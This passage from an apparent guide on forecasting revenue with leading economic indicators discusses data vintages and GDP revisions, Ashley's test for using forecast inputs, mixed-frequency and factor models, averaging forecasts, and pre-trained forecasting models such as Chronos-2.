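| Mattresses, three weekly series | Ranking of series and leads | Same model without indicators | Smaller for one series, larger for two |

For the tyre manufacturer, LASSO was less accurate than ETS at every horizon, although the industry, the method and several of the researchers were the same as in the earlier study. A plant manager had narrowed the database to 1,011 indicators, and the test covered two years. LASSO was 9% to 21% less accurate, even at the horizons where indicators had helped the tyre supplier. It was more accurate than the company's own method, Holt-Winters, whose error was 38% larger than that of ETS. Comparing LASSO only with Holt-Winters would again have made the indicators look successful.

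When the researchers simulated the plants' stock, however, the plants needed less stock with LASSO forecasts than with ETS forecasts to meet the same share of demand immediately. Their planned production also varied less from month to month. One possible reason is that stock depends on how errors add up over several months, so large errors that cancel out can affect stock less than smaller errors in the same direction. The study does not establish that this was the cause.

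Verstraete and colleagues report the largest gain over a strong benchmark. Their method repeats the previous year's seasonal pattern and uses indicators, as few as possible, only to forecast the trend. It reduced MAPE by 54.5% compared with the naive forecast, more than twice the reduction compared with the best conventional method, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Both comparisons test the whole method, so some of the gain may come from forecasting the trend and the seasonal pattern separately rather than from the indicators.

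The truck-parts study began with far fewer candidates, 34 indicators, of which seven had clear lead effects. The best forecasts came from combining several models. Combining often improves accuracy by itself, so the indicators may account for only part of the 2.38% improvement. A modified rule for choosing λ, designed to make the choice less sensitive to the sample, improved accuracy by 0.73% over the usual one-standard-error rule.

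McGorty and Yang's mattress project used a neural network rather than LASSO. The network forecast weekly sales from past sales, seasonal patterns and promotions, and they then added indicators one at a time and together. For each of three representative sales series, they ranked the indicators at leads of up to almost three years and tested the top ten. Two of the series had 260 weeks of data, with the last 52 reserved for the test, while the third had 90 weeks, with only 11 for the test.

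For two series, the network without indicators was the most accurate. For the third, most of the indicators helped, and the three best results came from using consumer sentiment from 12, 30 and 8 weeks earlier. Consumer sentiment is plausibly linked to mattress sales, because households can postpone buying a mattress when they feel insecure. But after ten attempts for each series, the best result is probably partly due to luck.

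The project also shows that searching over long leads can produce strange results. One combined set of inputs contained the US birth rate from 96 weeks earlier, along with consumer prices and Google searches for mattresses. After the search, it would be easy to explain the 96-week lead by the fact that many children move from a cot to a bed at about that age, but just as easy to explain a 30-week lead by parents starting to sleep badly. McGorty and Yang warn that relations at very long leads may be coincidences.

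### Drawing up a short list

The team forecasting industrial equipment sales has even less data than the tyre supplier, so it should write down its reasons for choosing each indicator before it looks at any correlations. For example, factories running close to full capacity may order more machines, which the segment delivers two or three quarters later, so the team would expect a positive correlation between capacity utilisation in manufacturing and later sales. New orders for durable goods might lead sales by one or two quarters, and spending on new factory buildings by three or four, because the machines are installed once the building is nearly finished.

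This gives the team three series at two leads each, or six candidates. If all six were irrelevant, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.34 with 24 quarters of revenue, compared with 0.64 for the best of 1,000 irrelevant series. If the team also rejects any candidate whose correlation has the wrong sign, the figure for six candidates falls to about 0.26. A measured correlation of 0.5 would then be worth taking seriously, but in a search through 1,000 series, chance alone would usually produce a higher one.

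The team can ask its salespeople how long customers take to decide, and use its own records to measure the time from order to delivery. These two delays give a better estimate of the lead than choosing the one with the highest correlation. If delivery times vary between customers, the effect should spread over neighbouring quarters, so a strong correlation at a lead of three quarters, with nothing at two or four, is more likely to be a coincidence.

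## Getting the indicator's values in time

An indicator that leads revenue by two quarters is useful only if its value has been published by the forecast date. A test on past data can easily hide this problem, because a spreadsheet downloaded today shows each quarter's GDP beside the same quarter's revenue. But statisticians published that GDP figure weeks after the quarter ended and have often revised it since.

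### What the team knows on October 5

Suppose the team makes its forecast on Monday, October 5, 2026, for the four quarters from October 2026 to September 2027. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP, normally publishes three estimates for each quarter. The growth rates below come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and the dates for 2027 from BEA's *Release Schedule*:

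| Date | What comes out |
|---|---|
| July 30, 2026 | GDP for April–June, first estimate: 1.5% |
| August 26 | GDP for April–June, second estimate: 1.5% |
| September 30 | GDP for April–June, third estimate: 2.2% |
| October 2 | Last share prices before the forecast |
| October 5 | The team makes its forecast |
| October 29 | GDP for July–September, first estimate: 3.4% |
| November 25 | GDP for July–September, second estimate: 4.3% |
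| December 23 | GDP for July–September, third estimate due |
| January 28, 2027 | GDP for October–December, first estimate due |
| October 28, 2027 | GDP for July–September 2027, first estimate due |

On October 5, the newest GDP figure covers April to June. The first estimate for July to September is 24 days away. The first estimate for the last quarter in the forecast is more than a year away, and by then the team will probably already know its own revenue for that quarter.

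Share prices are much more up to date. The team has them up to Friday's close, which gives it a complete average for July to September, and nobody will revise them. Capacity utilisation, a candidate on the team's short list, falls in between. The Federal Reserve publishes each month's figure around the middle of the following month, so the team has figures for July and August but not September.

The GDP figures in the table are annual rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Growth in the third quarter of 2025 was 4.4% at an annual rate but 1.1% at a quarterly rate, according to BEA. If a team fits its model to one kind of rate and then enters the other, the effect it gets will be about four times as large as it should be, or about a quarter as large.

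### Revisions and data vintages

BEA revises GDP because some of the best source data, such as tax records, take months or years to arrive. It usually publishes estimates about 30, 60 and 90 days after the quarter ends, an update every autumn and a more thorough one roughly every five years (BEA, 2026). BEA first estimated GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%, then lowered it to 1.6% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). The third estimate was 2.1%, and in September BEA raised the figure to 2.5%.

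Between 2000 and 2024, the first and third estimates of GDP growth differed by 0.52 percentage points on average. The average difference between the first estimate and the latest available one is larger, at 1.2 points, although the quarterly estimates are right about whether GDP rose or fell 95% of the time (BEA, 2023). The revision from 3.4% to 4.3% for July to September 2026 was large but not extraordinary. Revisions from the first to the second estimate have a mean of 0.10 points and a standard deviation of 0.63 (BEA, 2021). If they follow a normal distribution, about one in six quarters has a revision of at least 0.9 points in either direction.

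A data vintage is a statistic as it stood on a given date. The choice of vintage can change the result of a test even when the forecasts stay the same. *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Fildes and Stekler, 1999) compares evaluations of forecasts of US output growth for 1971 to 1976. The average error was 1.86 points against the figures available in 1976 but 1.55 points against the revised figures available in 1985, which happened to be closer to the forecasts.

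The greater danger for the team is testing a model on revised data. Suppose the test includes a forecast made in early June 2026. The spreadsheet now shows first-quarter growth of 2.5%, but the figure available that June was 1.6%. Using 2.5% would give the model information that nobody had at the time. The US leading index, for instance, looked less useful once researchers tested it on the data originally published.

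To avoid this, the team can rebuild the inputs for each past forecast date from the data vintage available then. The St. Louis Fed keeps old vintages of many series in ALFRED, a companion to FRED. If that is too much work, the team can at least shift each series by its publication delay and prefer indicators that are rarely revised. Forecasters often need recent data most, so waiting for the final figures does not solve the problem. *Forecasting with measurement errors in dynamic models* (2004), a Bank of England paper, notes that the latest observations give valuable clues about what is happening to the economy but are also likely to be the least accurately measured.

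### The shutdown of autumn 2025

Even an official calendar can fail. During the 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025, agencies stopped collecting and publishing much of their data. BEA cancelled the first estimate of GDP for July to September and eventually published two estimates instead of three. The delays then spread to the following quarter, as dates from BEA (2025), BEA's *Economic Release Schedule Update* and BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) show:

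| Release | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, July–September 2025, first figure | October 30 | December 23 |
| Foreign trade, September 2025 | November 4 | December 11 |
| Foreign trade, October 2025 | December 4 | January 8 |
| GDP, October–December 2025, first estimate | January 29 | February 20 |
| GDP, October–December 2025, second estimate | February 26 | March 13 |
| GDP, October–December 2025, third estimate | March 27 | April 9 |

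A team forecasting in early December 2025 had no estimate of third-quarter US GDP, when it would normally have had two. Its newest GDP figure was for a quarter that had ended five months earlier. The National's *US cancels third quarter GDP advance estimate after government shutdown* (2025) reports that the government would not publish its October consumer inflation and employment reports because it could not collect the survey data.

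If last quarter's GDP is not available in time, a model that needs it cannot run. The team should therefore keep its univariate forecast ready, or a second version of the model that uses GDP from one quarter earlier. If the team fills the gap with a guess, it should replace the guess once the actual figure is published. Otherwise the guess will remain in the data used to fit later models.

### Using only published values

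The safest way for the team to deal with unknown future values of the indicator is to use only values already available on the forecast date. The lag must then be at least as long as the horizon plus any publication delay. On October 5, the latest complete quarter of share prices is one quarter before the first quarter in the forecast and four before the last. For GDP, which is published later, the shortest lags are two and five quarters.

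An indicator can help only as far ahead as its lead. If capacity utilisation leads equipment sales by two quarters, its value for April to June helps to forecast October to December, and its nearly complete value for July to September helps to forecast January to March. For the remaining two quarters of the forecast, the team needs an indicator with a longer lead or must rely on the univariate forecast.

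This approach gives up any relation with a lag shorter than the shortest usable one. The tyre supplier's forecasts, for example, improved when LASSO had the indicators' actual future values. Suppose GDP growth affects revenue only in the same quarter, with a partial correlation of 0.4. If growth's correlation with its own value is 0.5 a quarter earlier and halves with each further quarter, growth from two quarters earlier will have a correlation of only about 0.1 with revenue, which is below the break-even level of about 0.2 for 24 quarters. The team also needs a separate equation for each horizon, because the usable lags differ.

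### Forecasting the indicator first

The team could instead forecast GDP growth and use that forecast to predict revenue. This lets it use the same-quarter relation, but any error in the GDP forecast becomes an error in the revenue forecast. The economist Richard Ashley worked out in 1983 when this does more harm than good. Let y be revenue growth and x GDP growth, both measured from their averages, and let e be everything else that affects revenue:

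y = bx + e

If x̂ is the forecast of x, the team predicts that revenue growth will be bx̂, and its error is

y − bx̂ = b(x − x̂) + e

Call the mean squared error of the GDP forecast M and the variance of e s². If the errors in the GDP forecast are unrelated to e, the revenue forecast has a mean squared error of

b²M + s²

If the team leaves GDP out, it in effect assumes average growth. Its error is then bx + e, with a mean square of

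b²V + s²

where V is the variance of GDP growth. Using the forecast therefore hurts whenever M is greater than V. This does not depend on the strength of the relation between GDP and revenue. If M exceeds V, a stronger relation makes the damage worse.

Suppose GDP growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points at an annual rate, and each extra point raises the team's revenue by 0.8%. With an error of 5% when it ignores GDP, the partial correlation is 0.4. The result depends on the quality of the GDP forecast, before any cost of estimating b:

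| Root mean squared error of GDP forecast | Error in revenue forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 (growth known) | 4.58% |
| 1.0 points | 4.65% |
| 2.0 points | 4.85% |
| 2.5 points | 5.00% |
| 3.0 points | 5.17% |
| 3.5 points | 5.37% |

A forecast can easily be worse than the average if it varies too much. If a forecast varies as much as actual growth and has correlation ρ with it, M = 2V(1 − ρ). Such a forecast is worse than the average whenever ρ is below 0.5, even though it contains some information.

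Ashley found that macroeconomic forecasts often failed his test more than a quarter or two ahead. Even a forecast that passes may not improve the revenue forecast. Allen's *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* reports from Ashley's tests that an improvement is always in doubt when M is more than about 0.7 of V. One reason is that past revenue already reflects part of what GDP is doing, so a good forecast from past revenue alone does better than assume average growth. The GDP forecast therefore has to beat the prediction of GDP growth implicit in past revenue, which is harder than passing Ashley's test.

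### A test with actual and forecast inputs

Allen illustrates the problem with a cranberry forecast. Ocean Spray, a growers' cooperative, needed early forecasts of the Massachusetts harvest to decide how many storage bins to lease. Allen had 48 years of yields and a model with a time trend and adjustments for new irrigation and harvesting methods. He then added December and February temperatures, first using the actual values and then forecasts of them.

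| Inputs | Mean squared error of yield |
|---|---|
| Past yields only (ARIMA) | 97.1 |
| Trend and farming methods | 57.3 |
| The same, plus actual temperatures | 48.9 |
| The same, plus forecast temperatures | 62.1 |

Forecasters call the test with actual temperatures *ex post* and the one with forecast temperatures *ex ante*. An ex ante forecast uses only what was known on the forecast date. In the ex post test, actual temperatures reduced the mean squared error by 15%, which shows that temperature affects the harvest. But in the ex ante test, the temperature forecasts used in December raised the error by 8%. Both figures are for the data used to fit the models, though Allen says that forecasts for 1980 to 1983 confirmed the results.

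The February temperature forecasts did the most to make the yield forecasts worse, even though they narrowly passed Ashley's test. Their mean squared error was 91% of the variance of February temperatures. The July forecasts failed the test, at 107%.

A revenue forecaster can learn more from running both the ex post and ex ante tests than from either alone. If an indicator fails even with its actual future values, the team can drop it. If it succeeds only with those values, the relation may be real, and the team should look for a longer lead or a better forecast of the indicator. Gajewar and Bansal reported only an ex ante test at Microsoft, so they could not make this distinction. But an ex post gain should never count as evidence that an indicator will improve real forecasts.

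### How accurate GDP forecasts are

Forecasting GDP is difficult even for the quarter already under way. A presentation from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compares early estimates with the latest figures for 1983 to 2009. The average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made early in the quarter it covered, was off by 1.6 percentage points of real growth. BEA's first estimate, made after the quarter had ended, was off by 1.3 points.

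If the misses follow a normal distribution, an average miss of 1.6 points corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 2.0. In the team's example, where growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that makes M 64% of V. The forecast passes the test but provides only about a third of the reduction in squared error that perfect knowledge of GDP would. These figures are for the current quarter, and a forecast for a year ahead would presumably be less accurate.

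Forecasts have also missed by wide margins in recent quarters. The government shutdown gave forecasters nearly two extra months to estimate growth in the third quarter of 2025. The consensus in Econoday's survey was still only 3.2%, according to CME Group, while BEA's first figure was 4.3%. All but one of the forecasts in Bloomberg's own survey were too low, according to its *US Economy Grows at Fastest Pace in Years With 4.3% GDP Gain* (2025). The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model estimates growth from monthly data before the official release. On August 26, 2026, its estimate for the third quarter was 4.6%, as InsuranceNewsNet's *LATEST THIRD-QUARTER GDP GROWTH ESTIMATE 4.6 PERCENT WED, 26 AUG 2026* (2026) reported. That was 1.2 points above BEA's first estimate, published in October, but only 0.3 points above the November revision. Two quarters are too few to judge average accuracy, but they show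 how much a forecaster's apparent success can depend on which release of the GDP figure is used for comparison.

The team can calculate M and V for any indicator whose past forecasts are available. With only a couple of dozen forecasts, though, a calculated ratio of 0.9 could easily have a long-run value above 1. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) presents formal tests of Ashley's criterion and applies them to six variables from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

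### Fitting the model to forecasts

Ashley's condition assumes that the team estimates b from actual GDP growth and then applies it to forecasts. A good alternative is to fit the model to past *forecasts* of GDP growth. If those forecasts were poor, they will have had little relation to revenue, and their coefficient in the regression will be small.

In the earlier notation, the new coefficient is b times ρ times the standard deviation of actual growth divided by that of the forecasts. The mean squared error becomes

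b²V(1 − ρ²) + s²

which is never larger than the error without GDP, as long as the team knows the coefficient. Suppose the forecasts vary as much as actual growth but have a correlation of only 0.3 with it. Multiplying them by the original 0.8 gives a revenue error of 5.16%, worse than leaving GDP out. Fitting the model to the forecasts shrinks the coefficient to 0.24 and reduces the error to 4.96%. Estimating that coefficient from 24 quarters would then push the error back up to about 5.1%, so the forecasts would still not be worth using, but they would do less damage.

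One of Allen's reviewers suggested the same approach. Allen had not seen it described anywhere and thought that, with unbiased forecasts, it would select the same variables as his own screening. Ashley returned to the subject in *On the Optimal Use of Suboptimal Forecasts of Explanatory Variables* (1985).

The practical difficulty is finding the old forecasts. The team needs forecasts made at the same horizon as the ones it will use, not later, better ones. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has a long archive for GDP, but forecasts of indicators such as spending on new factory buildings may be hard to find. The team can produce its own by running ARIMA as of each past date, although those forecasts have a different weakness.

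### What an ARIMA forecast of GDP can add

An ARIMA forecast of an indicator contains no information beyond the indicator's own past. In the simplest case, GDP growth is expected to move a fixed part of the way back to its average each quarter. If φ is the share of the gap that remains after one quarter, the forecast for h quarters after the latest known value is

x̂ = φʰx

The revenue forecast is then bφʰx, the latest known GDP growth multiplied by a number. The team could have estimated that number directly by regressing revenue on GDP growth h quarters earlier. Forecasting GDP with ARIMA first can make the estimate slightly more precise, because there are decades of GDP data from which to estimate φ. But it cannot help the team predict a recession when past GDP figures show no sign of one.

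Suppose φ is 0.4 and the latest known growth, for April to June, is 3 points below average. The growth forecast for October to December is then 0.48 points below average, which lowers the revenue forecast by 0.4%. For July to September 2027, five quarters after the latest figure, the growth forecast is only 0.03 points below average, so the team has done extra work to add practically a constant.

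Some ARIMA models do worse than that. If the software selects a model in which growth has no fixed average, it may carry the latest growth rate forward indefinitely. These forecasts vary as much as growth itself, so when growth rates a year apart are unrelated, M is about twice V, well above Ashley's limit. This could have contributed to the losses at Microsoft, where the indicator values also came from ARIMA models.

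A professional forecast or a nowcast such as GDPNow *can* add information because it draws on other data, like monthly spending, surveys, or news not yet reflected in GDP. If the team wants to forecast its indicator, this is the kind of forecast to look for.

### Working through scenarios

The team could also calculate revenue under several assumptions about GDP growth instead of predicting it. If each point of GDP growth adds 0.8% to revenue, revenue will be 3.2% lower in a quarter when GDP shrinks at an annual rate of 2% than in one when it grows at 2%. On revenue of $100 million, that is $3.2 million. A finance director can use this figure to decide how much cash to keep, even if adding GDP would not make the main forecast more accurate. The figure is uncertain, since with 24 quarters of data its 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about $6 million.

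Scenarios give up the single number that a budget or production plan usually needs. They are also hard to hold to account, because one of them will often turn out to be roughly right. Song, Li and Cai, in *Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19*, describe three teams that forecast visitor arrivals in 20 countries and regions during the pandemic. Each team prepared a mild, a medium and a severe scenario. The errors for 2021 are in multiples of a typical seasonal naive error, the error from repeating the figure for the same quarter a year earlier:

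| Team | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Europe | 9.1 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

The organisers ranked the teams by each team's most accurate scenario, which for all three was the severe one. A hotel chain planning for 2021 could not have known which scenario would be most accurate, and choosing the medium one as a compromise would have made its errors 62% to 82% larger. For 2019, before the pandemic, the best models had errors of only 1.0 to 1.2 on the same scale.

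Scenarios are easier to use and check when they have probabilities attached. *Scenario Forecasting for Global Tourism* assigns probabilities to combinations of tourism growth and economic growth, then scores them against what happened. A team that gives a recession a 20% chance can also calculate an average forecast, but it is then forecasting GDP, so Ashley's condition applies again.

### Two tourism competitions

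Some of the largest comparisons of forecasts with and without outside data come from tourism. Such data could help there, because visitor numbers plausibly depend on incomes at home, exchange rates and prices. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) used 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. Univariate methods forecast more accurately than models with explanatory variables. For yearly data, even the naive forecast was hard to beat.

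The paper's abstract does not specify whether the models with explanatory variables received actual or forecast future values. If they received forecast values, they may have lost because the forecasts of incomes and exchange rates were poor, but if they received actual values, the models themselves were at fault. Other researchers cannot easily repeat the test to find out, because only the univariate part of the data is publicly available, according to Free Range Statistics' *Tourism competition data* (2016).

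Two of the competition's organisers later tried to avoid the problem. In *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting*, Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun (2017) point out that the usual models first require forecasts of the economic variables, which are difficult to make in volatile times. They instead used only past values of those variables to forecast quarterly arrivals in Australia from six countries. The variables were relative prices, prices in New Zealand as an alternative destination, GDP in the visitors' home country and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They also tried share prices, but their selection methods rarely selected them.

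They then applied bagging, which refits a model to many resampled versions of the data and combines the forecasts, in this case by taking the median. The table shows how much each approach reduced MAPE compared with repeating the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. The ranges cover six ways of choosing the inputs:

| Quarters ahead | Past arrivals only | With past indicators | With past indicators and bagging |
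|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 20–26% | 30–31% |
| 2 | 20% | 15–19% | 21–24% |
| 3 | 22% | 8–22% | 13–20% |
| 4 | 22% | 8–23% | 16–20% |

The indicators almost never helped without bagging, but with it they improved forecasts one and two quarters ahead and made them worse three and four quarters ahead. The researchers did not apply bagging to the model that used only past arrivals, so some of the short-term gain may come from bagging rather than the indicators. When they excluded Japan and New Zealand, the best bagged model was more accurate than the model without indicators at all four horizons, but they made this exclusion after seeing the results.

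A later competition produced results more favourable to indicators. In 2023, *Annals of Tourism Research* and the International Institute of Forecasters invited forecasts of Chinese outbound travel as it recovered from the pandemic, and 24 teams took part. The forecasts were ex ante, so no team could use actual future values. According to *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (2026), including explanatory indicators improved accuracy, and combinations of models generally did better than single ones.

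The two results are compatible. China's borders had been almost closed, so recent travel figures were a poor guide to what would happen once they reopened, and univariate methods use little else. Outside information could therefore improve forecasts much more than it would in a normal year. The evidence is also narrower, since it covers one country's travellers during one unusual recovery. Each team chose its own methods, so the teams that used indicators may have been better forecasters in other ways. Explanatory indicators in tourism also need not be economic. The number of scheduled flights could be more useful than GDP, and airlines publish their schedules months ahead.

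## Choosing a model that takes in the indicator

Once the team has a short list of indicators and knows which values will be available on the forecast date, it needs a model that combines them with past revenue. With 24 quarters of data, each extra coefficient adds estimation error, so the team should prefer models with few coefficients. LASSO can select from a long list of indicators, but a simpler model is better for one or two.

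### Regression with ARIMA errors

In a regression with ARIMA errors, the indicator explains part of revenue growth and an ARIMA model forecasts the rest:

yₜ = a + bxₜ₋₂ + ηₜ

Here y is revenue growth, x is the change in the indicator two quarters earlier, and η is the growth that the indicator leaves unexplained. Ordinary regression treats η as unpredictable. In practice, if growth was higher than the indicator implied last quarter, it will often be higher again this quarter. In the simplest case, a fixed share φ of the gap carries over and the rest, ε, is unpredictable:

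ηₜ = φηₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Suppose the team applies this to its equipment sales, which were $60 million last quarter after seasonal adjustment. Its indicator is capacity utilisation, and the software estimates a at 1%, b at 0.8 and φ at 0.5. Utilisation rose by 0.5 points in January to March, which implied sales growth of 1.4% in July to September. Sales actually grew by 3.0%, or 1.6 points more. In April to June, utilisation fell by 1 point. The forecast for October to December is therefore

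1% + 0.8 × (−1%) + 0.5 × 1.6% = 1.0%

or sales of $60.6 million. A univariate model that carried over half of last quarter's gap from average growth would forecast 2.0%, or $61.2 million.

The team could instead use last quarter's growth as an input, as in the regression for Granger's test. In the model with ARIMA errors, a one-point rise in utilisation adds 0.8 points to growth in a single quarter. If last quarter's growth is an input with a coefficient of 0.5, the same rise adds 0.8 points in the first quarter, then 0.4, then 0.2, because higher growth in one quarter raises the forecast for the next. This model suits a company whose customers spread their orders over several quarters.

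*Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment* (Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic, 2017) includes a version of the second model that forecasts average growth over the whole horizon in one step. This version needs only indicator values already known on the forecast date.

### Monthly and daily data in a quarterly forecast

Capacity utilisation is monthly and share prices are daily, while the team's revenue is quarterly. Averaging the indicator over each quarter is easy but hides changes within the quarter. Giving each month its own coefficient triples the number to estimate, and 24 quarters of data are too few to estimate one for each of about 60 trading days.

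Mixed-frequency regression, also known as MIDAS (mixed data sampling), makes the weights follow a simple curve:

yₜ = a + b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ) + error

The weights w add up to 1, and x₁ is the value for the latest month or day. If each month counts half as much as the one after it, the weights for three months are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, starting with the latest. Suppose utilisation rose by 0.7 points in the first month and 0.2 in the second, then fell by 0.9 in the third. The simple average is zero, but the weighted change is −0.36 points because the latest month counts most. The regression estimates only b and the rate at which the weights shrink, however many months or days it uses.

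This kind of regression is most useful for forecasts one or two quarters ahead, when the latest few weeks of data can matter. On October 5, for instance, the team can use the utilisation figures for July and August without waiting for September's. For a forecast a year ahead, a quarterly average will probably work about as well. The earnings forecasts described earlier used this kind of regression.

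### Combining many indicators into one factor

If the short list contains ten plausible indicators that all follow the business cycle, the team can combine them into one. A factor model assumes that each indicator i is a multiple of a common factor f plus a part of its own:

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + uᵢₜ

The usual method, principal components, finds the weighted average of the indicators that captures as much of their shared movement as possible.

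Suppose each of the ten indicators has a correlation of 0.6 with the factor and their own parts are unrelated. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the average has a correlation of 0.92 with the factor. If the factor's partial correlation with revenue is 0.4, a single indicator's is 0.24 and the average's is 0.37. For the team, with its univariate error of 5%, the results would be:

| Added to the forecast | Expected error |
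|---|---|
| One indicator | 4.96% |
| Average of the ten | 4.75% |
| All ten, each with its own coefficient | 6.18% |

The team estimates principal components from the indicators alone, so it can use decades of data and can't fit the components to a chance match with revenue. But the strongest common movement among the indicators may have little to do with the segment's customers.

Leroux and colleagues compared several factor models with univariate methods on US data. Averages of forecasts and models with many predictors were best at forecasting growth in industrial production and employment. A simple ARMA model did better for changes in inflation, and large sets of predictors did not improve forecasts of the size of exchange-rate movements. Equipment sales probably resemble industrial production more than exchange rates, but a single segment has much more variation from causes specific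 to it than a national total does.

### Tree-based models

A random forest, like the one at Microsoft, averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a value higher than any in its training data. If quarterly revenue has grown from $80 million to $100 million, the model's forecast will stay at or below $100 million even if growth continues. Gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, has a similar weakness. Once an input is outside the range in the training data, moving it further out doesn't change the forecast. If the worst fall in GDP in the training data was 1%, both methods will give the same forecast for a fall of 1% and a fall of 4%.

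Forecasting growth instead of the level handles a steady trend, but not an unusually deep recession. If a recession were four times as deep as earlier ones, a linear regression would predict four times the effect. That may also be wrong, but the forecast would at least be lower.

Tree-based models are useful when an indicator matters only beyond some threshold, or only in combination with another input. Finding such patterns takes many observations, so a tree-based model makes more sense for a company with dozens of related product series than for one segment with 24 quarters of data.

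### A test on commercial vehicle orders

In *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand*, Andersson and Persson (2025) tested both kinds of model for a maker of commercial vehicles. The data were 35 series of monthly orders from 2014 to 2024, ranging from a total for 30 European countries to single product types in Germany and Spain. The outside inputs were GDP growth and the company's forecast of total vehicle registrations in each country, across all manufacturers. They used GDP growth because the level of GDP keeps rising beyond the range of the training data.

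The design is sound in several ways. They used a rolling origin and tested on 2024, which they had set aside before exploring the data. They also reconstructed which forecasts of the inputs had been available on each date. The table shows the root mean squared error, averaged over the series. LightGBM and XGBoost are both gradient-boosting methods:

| Model | Outside inputs | 1–3 months ahead | 4–6 months | 7–9 months | 10–12 months |
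|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | No | 284 | 323 | 388 | 461 |
| ARIMA | No | 345 | 361 | 368 | 391 |
| ARIMA | Yes | 305 | 312 | 348 | 380 |
| LightGBM | No | 342 | 363 | 369 | 375 |
| LightGBM | Yes | 309 | 312 | 303 | 308 |
| XGBoost | No | 341 | 385 | 343 | 367 |
| XGBoost | Yes | 322 | 363 | 370 | 437 |

Up to three months ahead, ETS without outside inputs was more accurate than any model with them. Beyond six months, LightGBM with the inputs was the most accurate, and its errors were 12% and 16% lower than those of the best model without them. This fits the idea that orders already reflect the current state of the economy and that outside information matters more in longer forecasts. But XGBoost, with the same inputs, became less accurate beyond six months, so the choice of model mattered as much as the inputs.

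Andersson and Persson added both inputs at the same time, so their results don't show how much GDP contributed. The registrations forecast is far more specific to the company's market and probably contributed more. The averages depend heavily on the largest series. On a percentage measure that gives every series equal weight, the inputs made ARIMA worse and LightGBM very slightly worse, although more than half of ARIMA's deterioration came from one series with almost no orders.

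### Averaging two forecasts

The team can average its univariate forecast with one that uses an indicator instead of choosing between them. If the univariate forecast is $104 million and the indicator forecast is $98 million, the average is $101 million. If revenue turns out to be $100 million, the average misses by $1 million, less than either forecast. If revenue is $95 million, the average misses by $6 million, which is better than the univariate forecast's $9 million miss but worse than the indicator forecast's $3 million miss.

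Over many quarters, the mean squared error of the average is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are 5.0% and 5.5% and their correlation is 0.7, the average has an error of 4.84%. A forecast that is worse on its own can therefore still improve the average.

When the two forecasts differ only in that one includes the indicator, averaging them has the same effect as halving the indicator's coefficient. This reduces the cost of a badly estimated coefficient by three-quarters but gives up some of the gain from a good indicator. With 24 quarters and a univariate error of 5%, the expected errors are:

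| True partial correlation | Indicator used in full | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.11% | 5.03% |
| 0.2 | 5.01% | 4.95% |
| 0.4 | 4.69% | 4.72% |
| 0.5 | 4.43% | 4.53% |

Averaging lowers the break-even correlation from 0.21 to about 0.12 and is the better choice for any correlation below about 0.35. Most single indicators probably fall below about 0.35, and the team can't measure the correlation precisely, so averaging is a sensible default.

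The team could also give more weight to the forecast that has been more accurate. In the tests by Leroux and colleagues, an average weighted by past accuracy was one of the two best methods for industrial production and employment, while a simple average was best for share returns at short horizons. Equal weights are safer when the team has only a few past errors to compare. As in the truck-parts study, part of any gain may come from combining forecasts rather than from the indicator.

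### Pre-trained forecasting models

A pre-trained forecasting model is a neural network already trained on a very large collection of time series. The team gives it their revenue history and receives a forecast, without fitting anything to their own data. Many early models accepted only one series at a time. Several recent ones, including TiRex-2, TimesFM-3.0, t0 and Amazon's Chronos-2, also accept outside series.

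*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in indicators. It first puts all the series on a common scale and cuts them into blocks of 16 periods. Some layers of the network combine information from different times within one series, and others combine information from different series at the same point in time. If the user knows an input's future values, the model uses them too. Otherwise it marks them as missing. The model forecasts a range of possible values for each future period, from very low to very high.

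The model learned how series relate to each other entirely from artificial data. Ansari and colleagues generated millions of series and linked them at random, some at the same moment and others after a delay. The model can recognise similar patterns in the history a user supplies. The team does not have to estimate a coefficient, but its only evidence of how its revenue relates to capacity utilisation is still the same 24 quarters.

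Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, measured what the extra series add. Their benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks, 42 of which include outside inputs that change over time. They ran the same models with and without these inputs. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a seasonal naive forecast, and the error measure covers the range of possible values as well as the central forecast. The last column is calculated from the two scores:

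| Model | Tasks | Extra information | Score without | Score with | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 42 | Outside inputs | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | 42 | Outside inputs known in advance | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| Chronos-2 | 35 | Past of related series | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1% |
| Toto-1.0 | 35 | Past of related series | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1% |

The last two rows come from tasks where the model forecast several related series together. It was given each series' past but not its future, as is usual with an economic indicator. The gain was tiny. *Chronos-2* (2025), an earlier report on the model, suggests that a long enough history of one series may already contain much of what the others could add. Granger's test checks for this.

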